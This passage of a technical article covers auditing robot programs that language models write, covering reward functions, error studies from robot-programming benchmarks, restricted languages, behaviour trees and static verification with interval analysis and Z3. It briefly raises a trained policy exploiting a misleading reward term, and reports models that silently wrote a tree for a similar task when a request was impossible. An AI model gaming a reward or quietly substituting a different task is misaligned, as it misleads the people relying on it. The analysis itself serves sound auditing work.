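The original name is `angular_velocity_penalty`, so a reader will expect faster spinning to be penalised more. But the minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as speed rises. It subtracts 0.12 from the total at a speed of 0.6, and only about 0.001 at 1.5. Only the trained hand's behaviour can show whether it exploits this.

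A human expert's idea of a sensible reward is also a poor guide to how well a reward will work. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones that they outperformed, and a few that did much better correlated negatively. High scores did not guarantee behaviour that people wanted. The researchers trained one simulated humanoid to run with the best automatic reward and another with a reward that the model had revised after a person described what to improve. They then showed videos of both to 20 people, who judged the running without reading any reward code. A large majority preferred the second humanoid, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

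### A whole skill behind one name

A generated program can leave the most to a learned component by calling a VLA. MAESTRO is one system whose programs can do this. In the extreme case, the mug program becomes a single line:

```python
vla("put the mug in the sink")
```

This is valid Python, but a reviewer learns no more from it than from the user's request. A tool that compares every `speed` value with 0.25 would pass it, because it contains no `speed` values.

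A program can keep more of the task in view by calling the VLA only where the robot touches something:

```python
vla("pick up the mug", timeout=10)
if not holding("mug"):
    stop()
while not near("sink"):
    move_toward("sink", speed=0.25)
vla("put the mug in the sink", timeout=10)
```

The program now fixes the order of the three stages, the speed of the journey, a time limit on each learned skill and what happens if the grasp fails. The VLA still controls the arm during each ten-second window, when the laptop may be within reach. `holding` may well be another neural network, in which case the program relies on one learned component to check another.

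### What documentation and tests can restore

The readable text covers less and less of the motion from the mug program to the single VLA call. The decline is uneven, because a program that writes cost functions can include the laptop when a program of plain steps leaves it out.

| Design | What the text fixes | What determines the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mug program | order of steps, speed, when the loop ends | detectors, the planner inside `move_toward` |
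| VoxPoser | places to seek and to avoid | detectors, map weights, planner |
| ReKep | relations between numbered points | keypoint proposals, point tracker, solver |
| Language to Rewards | results that earn reward | default weights, optimiser |
| Eureka | the reward during training | training run, trained network |
| Program that calls a VLA | the instruction, any checks around the call | the VLA's weights, camera images |

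Useful documentation for a detector would give the model and version behind `find`, what the function returns when there are two mugs or none, and error rates for conditions like those at the site. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 independent detections in a row without a mistake, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If all the test mugs were white china, the result would not support any claim about glass mugs.

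A planner's documentation should include its weights, and the software can log the chosen path with its cost. In the example with w, a log that also gave the next-best route would show that the route avoiding the laptop was chosen by a margin of only one unit of cost. Testers can also replace one part with a perfect substitute and see how many failures disappear, as Fu and colleagues did with object positions. This works best in simulation, where the true positions are available, because on a real robot someone has to measure them.

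A trained policy needs its own tests, because it may perform worse than the score reported for its reward function. For each final reward function, Ma and colleagues trained five policies, took the best result from ten saved versions of each, and averaged the five results. This average is a reasonable way to compare reward functions, but a particular robot runs only one version from one training run.

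The same goes for a VLA behind a function name. Its documentation can list the instructions, objects and rooms it was tested with, the number of trials and the failures. A reviewer can then check the string in the program against that list, and ask for trials with a laptop on the counter if there were none. All such results hold only for the version tested. If the network behind `find` is updated, someone has to repeat the 59 detections, even though the program text is unchanged.

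## Errors found in generated robot programs

A robot with accurate detectors and planners will still fail if its program sends it to the wrong room. Since 2023, researchers have collected such failures and sorted them by type. Developers have long since replaced the models in the oldest studies, so those error rates are out of date, but the types are still useful because some are much easier to notice in advance than others.

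### Programs that stop, and programs that ask for the impossible

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboEval, a benchmark for robots that drive around a building, carry things and talk to people. Programs can call eight primitives, including `go_to`, `ask`, `say`, `pick` and `place`. The benchmark has 16 tasks, each in 5 wordings. Each of five models wrote 50 programs for every wording, or 4,000 programs per model. The researchers ran the programs in a simple simulator without physics and sorted the failures into three groups.

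The first group is Python errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly used undefined variables, PaLM 2 and Code Llama mixed up data types, and StarCoder's programs often got stuck in loops. These errors are easy to detect, but they can stop a robot partway through a task, because Python doesn't raise an error for an undefined name until it runs the line containing it. If the last line of the mug program called an undefined function `put`, the robot would pick up the mug, carry it to the sink and then stop with the mug still in its gripper.

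In the second group, the Python is valid but the robot can't do what the program asks. Hu and colleagues found six causes:

- going to a place that doesn't exist
- picking up an object that doesn't exist
- picking something up when the gripper is already full
- putting something down when the gripper is empty
- asking a question when nobody is there
- asking a question with an empty list of possible answers

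The first two causes, where the model invented a place or an object, made up 33.7% of infeasible actions for GPT-3.5, 67.7% for PaLM 2, 73.2% for Code Llama and 80.5% for StarCoder. These are shares of the infeasible actions, so they don't show how often each model made such errors overall. An invented place is hard to spot by reading the code, because a call like `go_to("kitchen")` looks fine until the reader compares it with a list of the building's rooms.

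The third group contains programs that ran to the end without completing the task.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt had large effects on the generated programs. Some models failed to call `ask` when the instruction said "inquire" instead of "ask". GPT-4 got every program wrong for one of the 80 prompts, and StarCoder did for 39.

### "Come back and tell me"

Models did badly on RoboEval tasks that needed some common sense, but their trouble was mainly with the rest of the task. One such task sends the robot to every office to offer people a cupcake, a ham sandwich, a donut or beef jerky, after which it has to come back and report how many chose something savory. When Hu and colleagues scored only the common-sense part of these tasks, such as classing beef jerky as savory, most scores rose.

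Here is an invented program with the typical fault:

```python
count = 0
for room in get_all_rooms():
    if "office" in room:
        go_to(room)
        if is_in_room("person"):
            snack = ask("person", "What would you like?", SNACKS)
            if snack in ["ham sandwich", "beef jerky"]:
                count += 1
say(f"{count} people chose something savory.")
```

If `SNACKS` holds the four options, this is valid Python, and the robot can carry out every action. But the robot announces the result in the last office it visits, where the person who gave the instruction probably isn't. The program needs `start = get_current_location()` at the top, because after the loop that call would return the last office. It also needs `go_to(start)` before the last line.

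All of GPT-4's errors in the third group, and 67% to 96% of the other models' errors, were either speaking in the wrong place or getting the first or last action wrong. Hu and colleagues traced most of these errors to the phrase "come back and tell me". Tasks that named the destination, as in "return to the mail room", did not have this problem.

The same omission can also lead to an error in another group. Some models that had not recorded the starting point guessed one from the context. In a task about a grilled cheese sandwich, they sent the robot back to a kitchen that the prompt did not mention, and the simulator reported an infeasible action.

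### Facts in the prompt that the model ignored

In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) tested generated programs on a physical robot arm. The arm had to pick up a 25-millilitre measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a 500-millilitre beaker and put the cylinder back. ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 each wrote ten programs from the same prompt, and none of the 30 completed the task.

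Only 5 of the 30 programs had errors that stop the code from running properly, such as a missing import. But 29 contained what the researchers call factual errors, in which the model made up numbers even though the prompt had supplied the right ones. One program gives the beaker a height of 0.25 metres and a radius of 0.065 metres, so it would hold about 3.3 litres. A reviewer could find this mistake with a calculator, but probably wouldn't think to check, because both numbers seem reasonable for laboratory glassware.

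Physical errors, such as a harmful extra step, appeared in 28 programs. In one, the robot pours, moves to the beaker, lowers the cylinder and opens the gripper. The `pour` function already does everything necessary, and the steps after it make the robot drop the cylinder at the beaker.

Telling the models to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not solve the problem. Chen and Huang had more success when they provided a function that looks up an object's dimensions, so that the program no longer had to contain the numbers, and placed reminders about pouring next to the instruction itself. ChatGPT then completed the task in 60% of trials, Bard in 70% and LLaMA-2 in 40%. (The trial-by-trial results list eight successes out of ten for Bard, so one figure is wrong.) The number of programs with factual or physical errors fell to 5 out of 30, but the number with errors such as undefined names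 and missing imports rose from 5 to 12.

The test covered one task with ten trials per model, so the percentages are rough. The lookup function is still useful to auditors, because they can check one table of dimensions instead of searching for numbers in every new program.

### Failures that raise no error

*Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) describes RoboRepair, a system that three members of the RoboEval team later built to write a new program when the first one fails. RoboRepair records what the robot has done. After an error, it gives the model this record and asks for a recovery program that doesn't repeat finished steps.

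RoboRepair was tested on eleven simulated tasks in which something always goes wrong. With GPT-4o, it completed the task in 57% of runs, compared with 16% for the same researchers' earlier method, which writes a single program, even with examples of error handling in that method's prompt.

In three of the tasks, a primitive reports the error, for example because a conference room is locked. In the other eight, a person interrupts the robot. The 57% therefore depends heavily on someone being there to interrupt. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that if no primitive reports an error and no user steps in, the robot can continue doing the wrong thing without trying to correct it. The robot in the snack survey would be in this position, because `say` runs without error even in the wrong office.

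A language model can fail to fix its program even after receiving an error message. When asked for a cup of coffee, GPT-4o sent the robot to a room called "coffee machine", which did not exist, and then repeated the mistake in its recovery programs.

A recovery program can also contain a new fault that is easy to miss. In one printed example, the robot is collecting expense reports when a man named Danny interrupts to say that he will send his later. The recovery program is supposed to put Danny's report back if the robot is holding it. With a shorter variable name, the code is:

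```python
if prior["was_holding"] is "expense report":
    place("expense report")
```

The code compares text with `is`, which reads like plain English but tests whether two things are the same object in memory. The test for equal text is `==`. Two identical pieces of text can fail the `is` test, depending on how Python has stored them. If that happened here, the robot would leave with Danny's report and fail at its next `pick`, because it can hold only one object. Recent versions of Python print a warning about this use of `is`, but the program still runs.

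### Code that runs and code that works

In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues found that generated code was less likely to run at all when the models had to work with low-level primitives. The open-source models had particular trouble in early trials, so the researchers added usage examples to the documentation, which helped almost every model. Task success also fell with low-level primitives, only partly because more code failed to run.

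Some of the code ran but left out an essential step. When asked to stack a red cube on a green one, a small open-source model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote a program that located both cubes, moved the gripper to a point 5 centimetres above the green cube and opened it. The robot had never picked up the red cube. A reader can find this mistake in a few seconds, but Python raises no error. Further training, with rewards for programs that worked, raised the model's success at stacking from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 3 to 19 out of 25 trials on a physical arm.

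### When the hand never gets there

The programs in CaP-X could usually call an object detector. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) removes the detector, along with depth cameras and ready-made grasps. To locate a mug, the model can choose the same point on it in two images taken from different positions, and a function calculates where the two lines of sight meet. The function doesn't check whether the model chose the right pixels.

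The benchmark has 25 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms, and each task always starts from the same scene. Nine configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that passes images to the model and carries out its calls), made three attempts at every task. Of the 675 attempts, 184 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.3% for GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the robot had to set a mug down in the middle of the table with its left arm and hang it on a rack with its right, and one of 27 attempts succeeded.

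Lyu and colleagues then compared the recorded movements in the 491 failed attempts with the places the hand would have had to reach, and assigned each attempt to the earliest difficulty they could find:

- In 280 attempts, the records did not confirm that the hand had arrived at the right region.
- In 77, they did not confirm that the robot had control of the object.
- In 122, the robot reached the region but did not achieve the subgoal, or achieved it and lost it again.
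- Six attempts failed only because of the gripper's final state, and six remained unresolved.

Lyu and colleagues point out that these stages show where a difficulty arose but not why. The 280 attempts include some in which the model never requested a suitable target, the planner refused the movement, or the hand ended up somewhere else. Some models may have run out of calls. Five configurations mostly called functions one at a time instead of combining them in programs, and they reached the call limit in 212 of 375 attempts.

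Between 0.46% and 8.92% of the submitted programs raised a Python error or broke the rules of the sandbox. The robot's movements failed much more often, leaving 14.8% to 33.2% of actions incomplete. The planner rejected about half of these, and most of the others stalled. A movement that the planner accepted could still hit something, because the planner's collision check covers only the robot's own body, not the table or the objects.

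### Where each kind of error shows

None of these studies followed the same errors from the code through simulation to a physical robot, so the table below is a judgement based on their examples.

| Error | In the text | In simulation | What may show only on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name or missing import | yes | yes, if the run reaches that line | errors in branches that no simulated run entered |
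| Invented room or object | only with a list of the real ones | yes, if the simulated site matches the real one | a room that someone has locked or renamed |
| Missing step, such as a grasp or a return | yes, if the reader keeps track of where the robot is and what it holds | yes, if a test looks for it | a step that only the real site requires |
| Invented measurement | only with the true value at hand | yes, if the simulated objects have the right size | objects that nobody measured |
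| Wrong position estimated from an image | rarely | often, if the program works from simulated camera images | effects of glare, shadows and poor calibration |
| Slipping grasp or missed placement | rarely | sometimes | effects of friction, weight and wet surfaces |

### Have errors moved from the text to geometry and contact?

The apparent shift in errors between the 2023 and 2026 studies may partly reflect differences in what the benchmarks test. In 2023 models used undefined variables and invented rooms, while in 2026 most of their code runs but the robot's hand ends up in the wrong place. RoboEval could not have detected a misplaced hand because its simulator has no physics, and `pick` works as long as the object is in the room and the gripper is empty. The mug program would pass there even if the real gripper always closed beside the mug. CodeActionBench has no rooms for models to invent,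 and it includes geometric tasks that RoboEval lacks.

Chen and Huang's results are also evidence against a simple shift over time in which kind of error is most common. In their 2023 tests on a physical arm, errors that Python can't detect already far outnumbered the others. When they changed the prompt, the same three models made more errors that Python can detect than errors it can't.

The error rates don't measure the same thing either. In RoboEval a Python error ended the run, whereas in CodeActionBench the model receives the error message and can easily correct the mistake in another program. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an error in 5.5% of its programs, but it submitted about 39 programs per attempt, so it averaged about two errors per attempt.

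Comparing models on the same tasks is fairer, and it supports the narrower claim that as models get better at reaching the right place, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from holding and placing objects. In 38% of the 99 failures by the three strongest configurations in CodeActionBench, the hand was never confirmed to have reached the right region. For the other six configurations, the figure was 62%. Python errors explain little of the difference in success. With the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5 had a slightly lower error rate than Claude Opus 5 (2.3% against 2.8%), yet it succeeded in 2 of 75 attempts and Opus in 37.

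Some geometric errors are still visible in the program's text. Fu and colleagues report that models nearly always wrote their own functions for converting between coordinate systems when they weren't given any, and sometimes got them wrong. A reviewer can check such a function by hand. A program in CodeActionBench may also contain the coordinates of the pixel that the model took for a mug's handle, such as column 412, row 233. The numbers alone don't show whether the pixel is right, but a reviewer who has the saved camera image can mark the pixel and see whether it lies on the handle.

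## Restricted robot languages compared with general Python

Some researchers have the language model write in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language restricted to the operations one application needs. This makes some faults impossible to write. The model can't send a robot to a room that doesn't exist if `go_to` accepts only names from the building's list of rooms, and it can't write an endless loop if the language has no `while`. General Python allows both faults. The restrictions also rule out some useful programs.

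### What to leave out

Imports are an obvious feature to remove because they let a program reach files, the network and any installed software package. If imports and Python's built-in ways around the ban are both blocked, the program can affect the world only through the listed primitives, and an auditor can read that list.

The ban can rule out useful code. In one of the physical trials in CaP-X, Fu and colleagues told a robot to take the elevator downstairs. The robot stood at an angle to the wall, so the program had to work out which way to push the button. It used a routine from SciPy, a scientific Python package, to fit a plane to the camera's 3D points on the wall, then calculated the direction perpendicular to that plane.

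A DSL can also forbid free arithmetic on poses, which are positions combined with orientations. In Python a position is a few numbers, and a program can add a position measured from the camera to a position measured from the robot's base without raising an error. If the language offers only functions like `above(mug, 0.10)`, the model can't make this mistake. But it also can't move a block 5 centimetres to the right unless someone has supplied a function for that.

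Factories already use restricted robot languages. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) gives the example of RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, which has stricter syntax and execution rules than Python.

*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a much smaller language, Robot Skill Language, which has twelve commands and no loops or conditions. A compiler checks each program and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. The guarantee in the title covers only syntax, so the compiler would accept a well-formed program that sends the robot to the wrong table. Numbers have to be positive so that `FORWARD` can't move the robot backward, although the definition of a number in the printed prompt allows a minus sign. With only positive coordinates, `GOTO` can reach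 just a quarter of the floor around the map's origin.

The mug task shows how small this language is:

```
APPROACH mug;
GRASP mug;
APPROACH sink;
```

The program has to end there, because none of the twelve commands releases an object. No command takes a speed either, so compliance with the site's speed limit depends entirely on the code behind `APPROACH`.

### Why no tool can check every Python program

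No auditing tool can correctly answer a question such as "could this ever carry the mug over the laptop?" for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those that have the same answer for all programs.

The argument fits in three lines. Suppose `is_safe` always returned the right answer to the laptop question. Then someone could write:

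```python
def contrary():
    if is_safe(contrary):
        carry_over_laptop()
```

If `is_safe` returns true, the robot carries the mug over the laptop. If it returns false, the robot does nothing, which is safe. The answer is wrong either way, so `is_safe` can't exist. Real tools for general languages therefore have to leave some programs undecided or reject some harmless ones.

The proof needs a language powerful enough to run `is_safe` inside the program under test. A small language can rule this out, and a tool can then settle some questions for every program in the language, including whether it ends. Suppose the language has only calls, `if` and loops over finite lists, that functions can't call themselves, and that every call to a primitive returns within a known time. A limit T on the running time then follows from the text:

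T(A, then B) = T(A) + T(B)

T(if c then A, else B) = T(c) + max(T(A), T(B))

T(A for each of n items) = n · T(A)

T is finite for every program built from these parts, however deeply the loops are nested, as long as the lists do not change while a loop runs. In Python, a loop that appends an item to the list it is iterating over on every pass runs until the memory is full.

### A mug program that has to end

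The original mug program loops until `near("sink")` returns true, which may never happen. Here is a version with a bounded loop and a typed speed:

```python
mug = find("mug")
pick(mug)
for step in range(40):
    if not near("sink"):
        move_toward("sink", speed=Speed.SLOW)
if near("sink"):
    place("sink")
else:
    stop()
```

`Speed` is a type with two values, `CREEP` for 0.10 metres per second and `SLOW` for 0.25. Suppose `find` takes at most 2 seconds, `near` 0.1 seconds, `move_toward` 1 second, and `pick` and `place` 15 seconds each. The longest possible run is

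2 + 15 + 40 × (0.1 + 1) + 0.1 + 15 = 76.1 seconds

and the robot travels at most 10 metres toward the sink. As long as the language enforces the type, no program can request 0.4 metres per second, so the program keeps the speed rule without having to detect people. In return, the robot moves slowly even in an empty room.

The laptop rule is no easier to check, because the program text still doesn't show the route. A robot that runs out of passes could also stop with the mug directly above the laptop.

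Some robot jobs also shouldn't end. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026), a language model programmed a robot to greet visitors and guard a location, both of which go on indefinitely. A designer can still put a time limit on each round of sensing and acting.

### Eight functions inside Python

Hu and colleagues built CodeBotler to write and run the kind of program that RoboEval tests. They call its language an embedded DSL, meaning that it uses Python's grammar and interpreter. Its eight functions are the RoboEval primitives, such as `go_to` and `ask`. Each call to a robot skill sends a message to the robot's own software, so a program can often run unchanged on another robot. It can often work in another building too, because `get_all_rooms` supplies the rooms.

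Embedding adds these eight functions to Python but removes none of the language's features. Programs in the RoboEval tests could therefore still get stuck in loops or pass `go_to` the name of an invented room, since it accepts any text.

A language embedded in Python is restricted only if something enforces the restriction. Code as Policies, for example, searches generated code for forbidden constructs. The `Speed` type also needs enforcement, because Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program. Python would accept `speed=0.4` unless a separate checker examined the program first or `move_toward` tested the value itself.

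### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree replaces the program text with a diagram of skills and conditions. According to *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), such trees first appeared in computer games. A signal called a tick passes repeatedly from the root to the leaves, and each leaf returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a selector node runs them in order until one succeeds. For example, an instruction to look in the pantry and, if that fails, in the fridge becomes a selector with two branches.

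In *Code-BT* (2025), a language model writes Python under set rules, and software extracts the actions and control logic from the code to build a behavior tree. *Code-BT* reports improvements of 16.67% to 29.17% in tree generation.

In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot supplies the restrictions on the behavior trees that a coding agent writes. The agent first requests a contract from the robot's server that lists the available skills, their parameter types and the permitted kinds of node. Before a tree runs, the robot's software checks it against the contract, and the agent gets up to five retries.

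A tree can pass this check and still fail at its task. On 60 simulated tasks, the small open model Gemma4:31b wrote a valid tree at the first attempt in 85% of cases but succeeded in only 50%. In most of the failures, the tree passed the check but then stopped with an error, for instance because the robot tried to grasp something when its gripper was already full. When the contract also included templates for common patterns such as searching several places, success rose from 50% to 83% for Gemma4:31b and from 93% to 97% for the larger Sonnet 4.6.

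Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that the skills couldn't fulfil. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma refused five. On a physical robot, each refused seven. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for a similar task. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it could have the robot drive somewhere and wait. An auditor who saw only the tree would find no error.

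### Planning languages

With the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the model doesn't even choose the order of the steps. An engineer describes each action by its preconditions and effects:

```
(:action place
  :parameters (?x ?where)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (at ?where))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?where) (not (holding ?x))))
```

In PDDL, the model writes the starting facts and a goal, such as `(on mug sink)`, and a planner searches for actions that lead from those facts to the goal. The planner can't produce a plan that places a mug the robot isn't holding, a mistake that a small model in CaP-X made in Python. In PDDL's basic form, the number of possible situations is finite (20 true-or-false facts give 2²⁰, about a million), so a planner can in principle always find a plan or establish that none exists.

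The auditor has a short goal to read, but if that goal is wrong, the planner will find a valid plan for the wrong task. The auditor also needs to check the action descriptions, especially when software has learned them. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one such system, InterPreT, which learns conditions from people's feedback and compiles them into PDDL.

*Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) objects that methods of this kind need a carefully designed planner and custom integration for each task. It instead has the model write the search and the checks as code, so the auditor must again read general programs.

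| Design | What the model writes | What stops an invalid program | Does every run end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBotler (Hu and colleagues) | Python with eight added functions | an error at the faulty line, during the run | no |
| Robot Skill Language (Chen and colleagues) | a list of commands | the compiler | yes, if every command ends |
| Behaviour tree with a contract (Salfity and colleagues) | a tree of skills and conditions | the robot's checking software | no, a tree can patrol forever |
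| PDDL | starting facts and a goal | the planner | yes, if every action ends |

### Blocking invalid programs while the model writes

A compiler rejects an invalid program after the model has finished writing it. Training a model on a restricted language, as *BTGenBot-2* (2026) does with a small model and behaviour trees, makes valid output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees valid output by using a parser to work out, before the model picks each token, which tokens could continue a valid program, and setting the probability of all others to zero. RT-2's decoding software similarly restricts the model's output to valid action tokens.

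Suppose the model has written `speed=` and, treating each option as one token for simplicity, gives `0.4` a probability of 70%, `Speed.SLOW` 20% and `Speed.CREEP` 10%. The grammar excludes `0.4`, so `Speed.SLOW` rises to 67% and `Speed.CREEP` to 33%. Berenz and colleagues mention a similar use of grammars to translate instructions into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

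The method guarantees only the form of the program. It could also worsen the problem with impossible requests, because a model that can write only valid robot programs can't refuse a request. A grammar for robots should therefore include a statement for refusing, such as `cannot_do("no skill for elevators")`.

### The price of a small vocabulary

CaP-X provides the best evidence on how much models depend on the functions they are given. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks, with one program per trial, in four tiers:

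| Tier | Functions | Source of object positions | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | high-level | simulator | no |
| S2 | high-level | vision models | no |
| S3 | low-level | vision models | yes |
| S4 | low-level | vision models | no |

Average success fell at each step from S1 to S4. Only the step from S2 to S3 removes the high-level functions, but it also adds the usage examples that helped almost every model. Removing the functions alone would therefore probably reduce success by more than the measured drop.

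No model in S4 matched the 88.5% average of the researchers' own scripts. But the models had a single attempt, while the researchers spent a few hours debugging their scripts for the simple tasks and two to three weeks for each of the hardest.

All four tiers use ordinary Python, so the results show the value of good functions but provide little evidence about the effect of restricting programs to those functions. A DSL depends even more on good functions, because its programs can't work around a missing one.

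One workaround from CaP-X shows what a fixed function can rule out. To wipe up a brown spill, the program had one vision model point at the spill and a second outline the area around that point. If the first model found nothing, the program used the second to search for a "stain", then for "brown liquid", and gave up only if both searches failed. The language model couldn't have written this sequence if it had only a ready-made `find("spill")`. A designer could build the sequence into `find`, but would have to think of it in advance.

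The advantage of high-level functions also shrinks when a model can revise its code. With text feedback between attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones. However, an auditor has more to read, because programs that use low-level functions are longer and revision often produces several per task.

### Where the audit goes

The rewritten mug program is easy to approve partly because the difficult work happens inside `move_toward`. A DSL may therefore only move the audit from the programs to the functions they call.

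Defenders of a restricted language can reply that engineers write its functions once and can test them thoroughly, while every generated program is new. Suppose the functions take 2,000 lines, each program that uses them takes 10, and an equivalent program in general Python takes 100. From the 23rd program on, an auditor of the restricted language has read less code in total. The saving disappears if the functions keep changing or if the model writes them itself.

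Berenz and colleagues tested their language, PLAYFUL, in which rules link conditions to actions and Python functions carry out the details. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both the rules and the functions for the greeting and guarding behaviours. Without further guidance, it put much of the decision-making into the Python functions. An expert then wrote guidelines, one of which requires safety constraints to be visible in the PLAYFUL script.

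Both versions worked on the robot, but the version with the guidelines had more of its logic in the script. The researchers counted conditions, priorities and similar pieces of logic. With the guidelines, 76 were in the script and 19 in Python. Without them, 40 were in the script and 41 in Python, so someone who read only the script would have missed about half the logic.

The guidelines also strengthened the "write once" reply. With the guidelines, the guarding behaviour reused 225 lines of Python from the greeting behaviour and added 144. Without them, it reused 47 and added 263. These counts come from two simple behaviours on one robot, but they suggest that choosing a language isn't enough to keep a robot's rules where an auditor will look for them.

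## Checking a program without running it

A static check analyses a program's text before the robot moves, so it uses no robot time and can cover situations that tests miss. Restricted languages are easier to check, but most of the systems described so far generate ordinary Python, and a tool cannot answer every question about a Python program. The available checks range from searches for forbidden words to proofs that cover every possible input. The stronger checks require people to specify more about what the program should do.

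### Forbidden names and syntax rules

Code as Policies has one of the simplest checks. Before running a generated program, Liang and colleagues check that it contains no import statements, no names that begin with a double underscore (Python keeps these for its own internals) and no calls to `exec` or the similar `eval`. A list of forbidden names is not a security boundary. It also doesn't restrict motion, so the mug program would still pass if its speed were changed from 0.4 to 40.

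Rules about particular calls need the program's syntax tree. To enforce the speed limit, a tool can visit every call to `move_toward`, find the argument named `speed` and compare it with 0.25. It would flag the fourth line of the mug program and ignore a `0.4` in a comment. With other rules, the tool can report a `while` loop with no limit on its iterations, or a call to an undefined function.

Software companies already check model-written code this way. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeShield, a Meta tool that applies such rules in eight programming languages. It checks for security faults, such as database queries built from untrusted text, so a robotics team would have to write its own rules about speeds and grippers.

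A syntax rule matches patterns in code but doesn't compute values, so it can't be used to tell whether `speed=v` will make the robot go too fast.

### Types and ranges

A type checker compares what each function returns with what the next one accepts. Suppose the builders declare that `find` returns either an object or `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and that `pick` accepts only an object. The type checker rejects the mug program because its second line passes the result of `find` to `pick` without checking for `None`. The model has to add a branch for when there is no mug on the counter. Types can also prevent a program from confusing positions measured from the camera with positions measured from the robot's base. But the type checker relies on the builders' declarations, so if `find` actually returns its best guess when there is no mug, the program can pass the check and the robot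 may still pick up a bowl.

Interval analysis follows ranges of values through the arithmetic. Suppose a program computes its speed like this:

```python
speed = base * factor
move_toward("sink", speed=speed)
```

Let `base` lie between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second and `factor` between 0.5 and 1.5. The extremes of a product lie at the ends of the two ranges, so the tool multiplies each pair of ends:

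0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45

The speed lies between 0.05 and 0.45, so the limit of 0.25 is unproved. Changing the first line to `speed = min(base * factor, 0.25)` narrows the range to 0.05 to 0.25, which proves the limit. The upper bound holds even if the ranges of `base` and `factor` are wrong. This clipping works just as well on the numbers from a VLA.

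An "unproved" program may still obey the rule. Suppose an earlier line sets `factor = 0.15 / base`. As `base` goes from 0.1 to 0.3, `factor` goes from 1.5 to 0.5, so both ranges are the same as before, but the speed is now always 0.15. Interval analysis still gives 0.05 to 0.45, because it stores a range for each variable but not the relationship between them.

### Proofs about every input

A solver can keep that connection. Z3, a widely used solver, takes a set of conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To prove the speed limit, a tool gives Z3 the program's arithmetic together with the opposite of the limit:

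0.1 ≤ base ≤ 0.3

factor = 0.15 / base

speed = base × factor

speed > 0.25

No values satisfy all four conditions, so the speed never exceeds 0.25. If `factor` could take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, Z3 would return a counterexample, such as a base of 0.3 with a factor of 1.5. The model could then use the counterexample to repair the program. Z3 may give no answer on harder problems.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, put 174 model-written Python programs through most of the checks described so far. The programs control a simulated steel mill, not a robot arm. A hot slab goes between rollers several times, and before each pass the program chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The audit runs 29 checks on the syntax tree, for faults such as unguarded divisions, and then does an interval analysis.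 It also checks the program against 11 specifications of how it should behave, using Z3 where possible and otherwise running the program on 207 test inputs. The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

For 55% of the programs, interval analysis couldn't confirm that the thickness reduction stays within its bounds. But Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 programs and all valid inputs: the slab never ends up thinner than its target, no pass exceeds the mill's limit, and no program requests a negative reduction. Valid inputs are those within stated ranges, such as a target thickness of 5 to 15 millimetres. The proofs also apply only to runs that finish normally, so they don't rule out a crash.

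These three proofs depend more on the mill's interface than on the programs. At each step, the program receives a list of permitted reductions, which excludes any that would overshoot the target or exceed the limit. The proofs show that every reduction on the list has the three properties. Siboni and colleagues used test inputs to check that the programs choose from the list, and their simulator enforces this anyway.

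Properties that depend on a program's own logic were harder to prove. Under one specification, a program must not command faster rolling when the force on the rollers is higher. To check this, the audit gave Z3 two copies of the program with inputs that differed only in the force. Z3 proved the property for 45 programs and found counterexamples for 2. The audit couldn't translate enough of the other 127 for Z3 to check them, typically because they used array operations or helper functions. On a robot, the same method could check that a program never sets a higher speed when a person is closer.

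The audit software produced false proofs at first. When it couldn't translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value. For the highest-scoring program, it therefore passed Z3 a reduction that was always zero, and Z3 proved that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The actual program takes off 2.0 millimetres at a thickness of 7.00 millimetres but requests only 0.7 at 7.05. The same fault produced proofs of this property for 63 programs. Another check compared a fixed formula with itself, so every program passed. Siboni and colleagues found these faults by running the audit on all 174 programs, and corrected them. Such proofs apply to the original program only if the translation from Python is correct, so it matters how that translation was tested.

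### The laptop rule as a formula

The site's rule about the laptop applies to every moment of a run. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, can state it like this:

G ¬(holding(mug) ∧ above(mug, laptop))

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The task itself could be written as F in(mug, sink), where F means "now or at some later moment".

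A model checker takes a formula and a simplified model of the system, and visits every state that the model can reach. For the mug program, each state could record where the robot's hand is and whether it holds the mug. The program text doesn't fix the route, so the model has to allow both ways to the sink:

```
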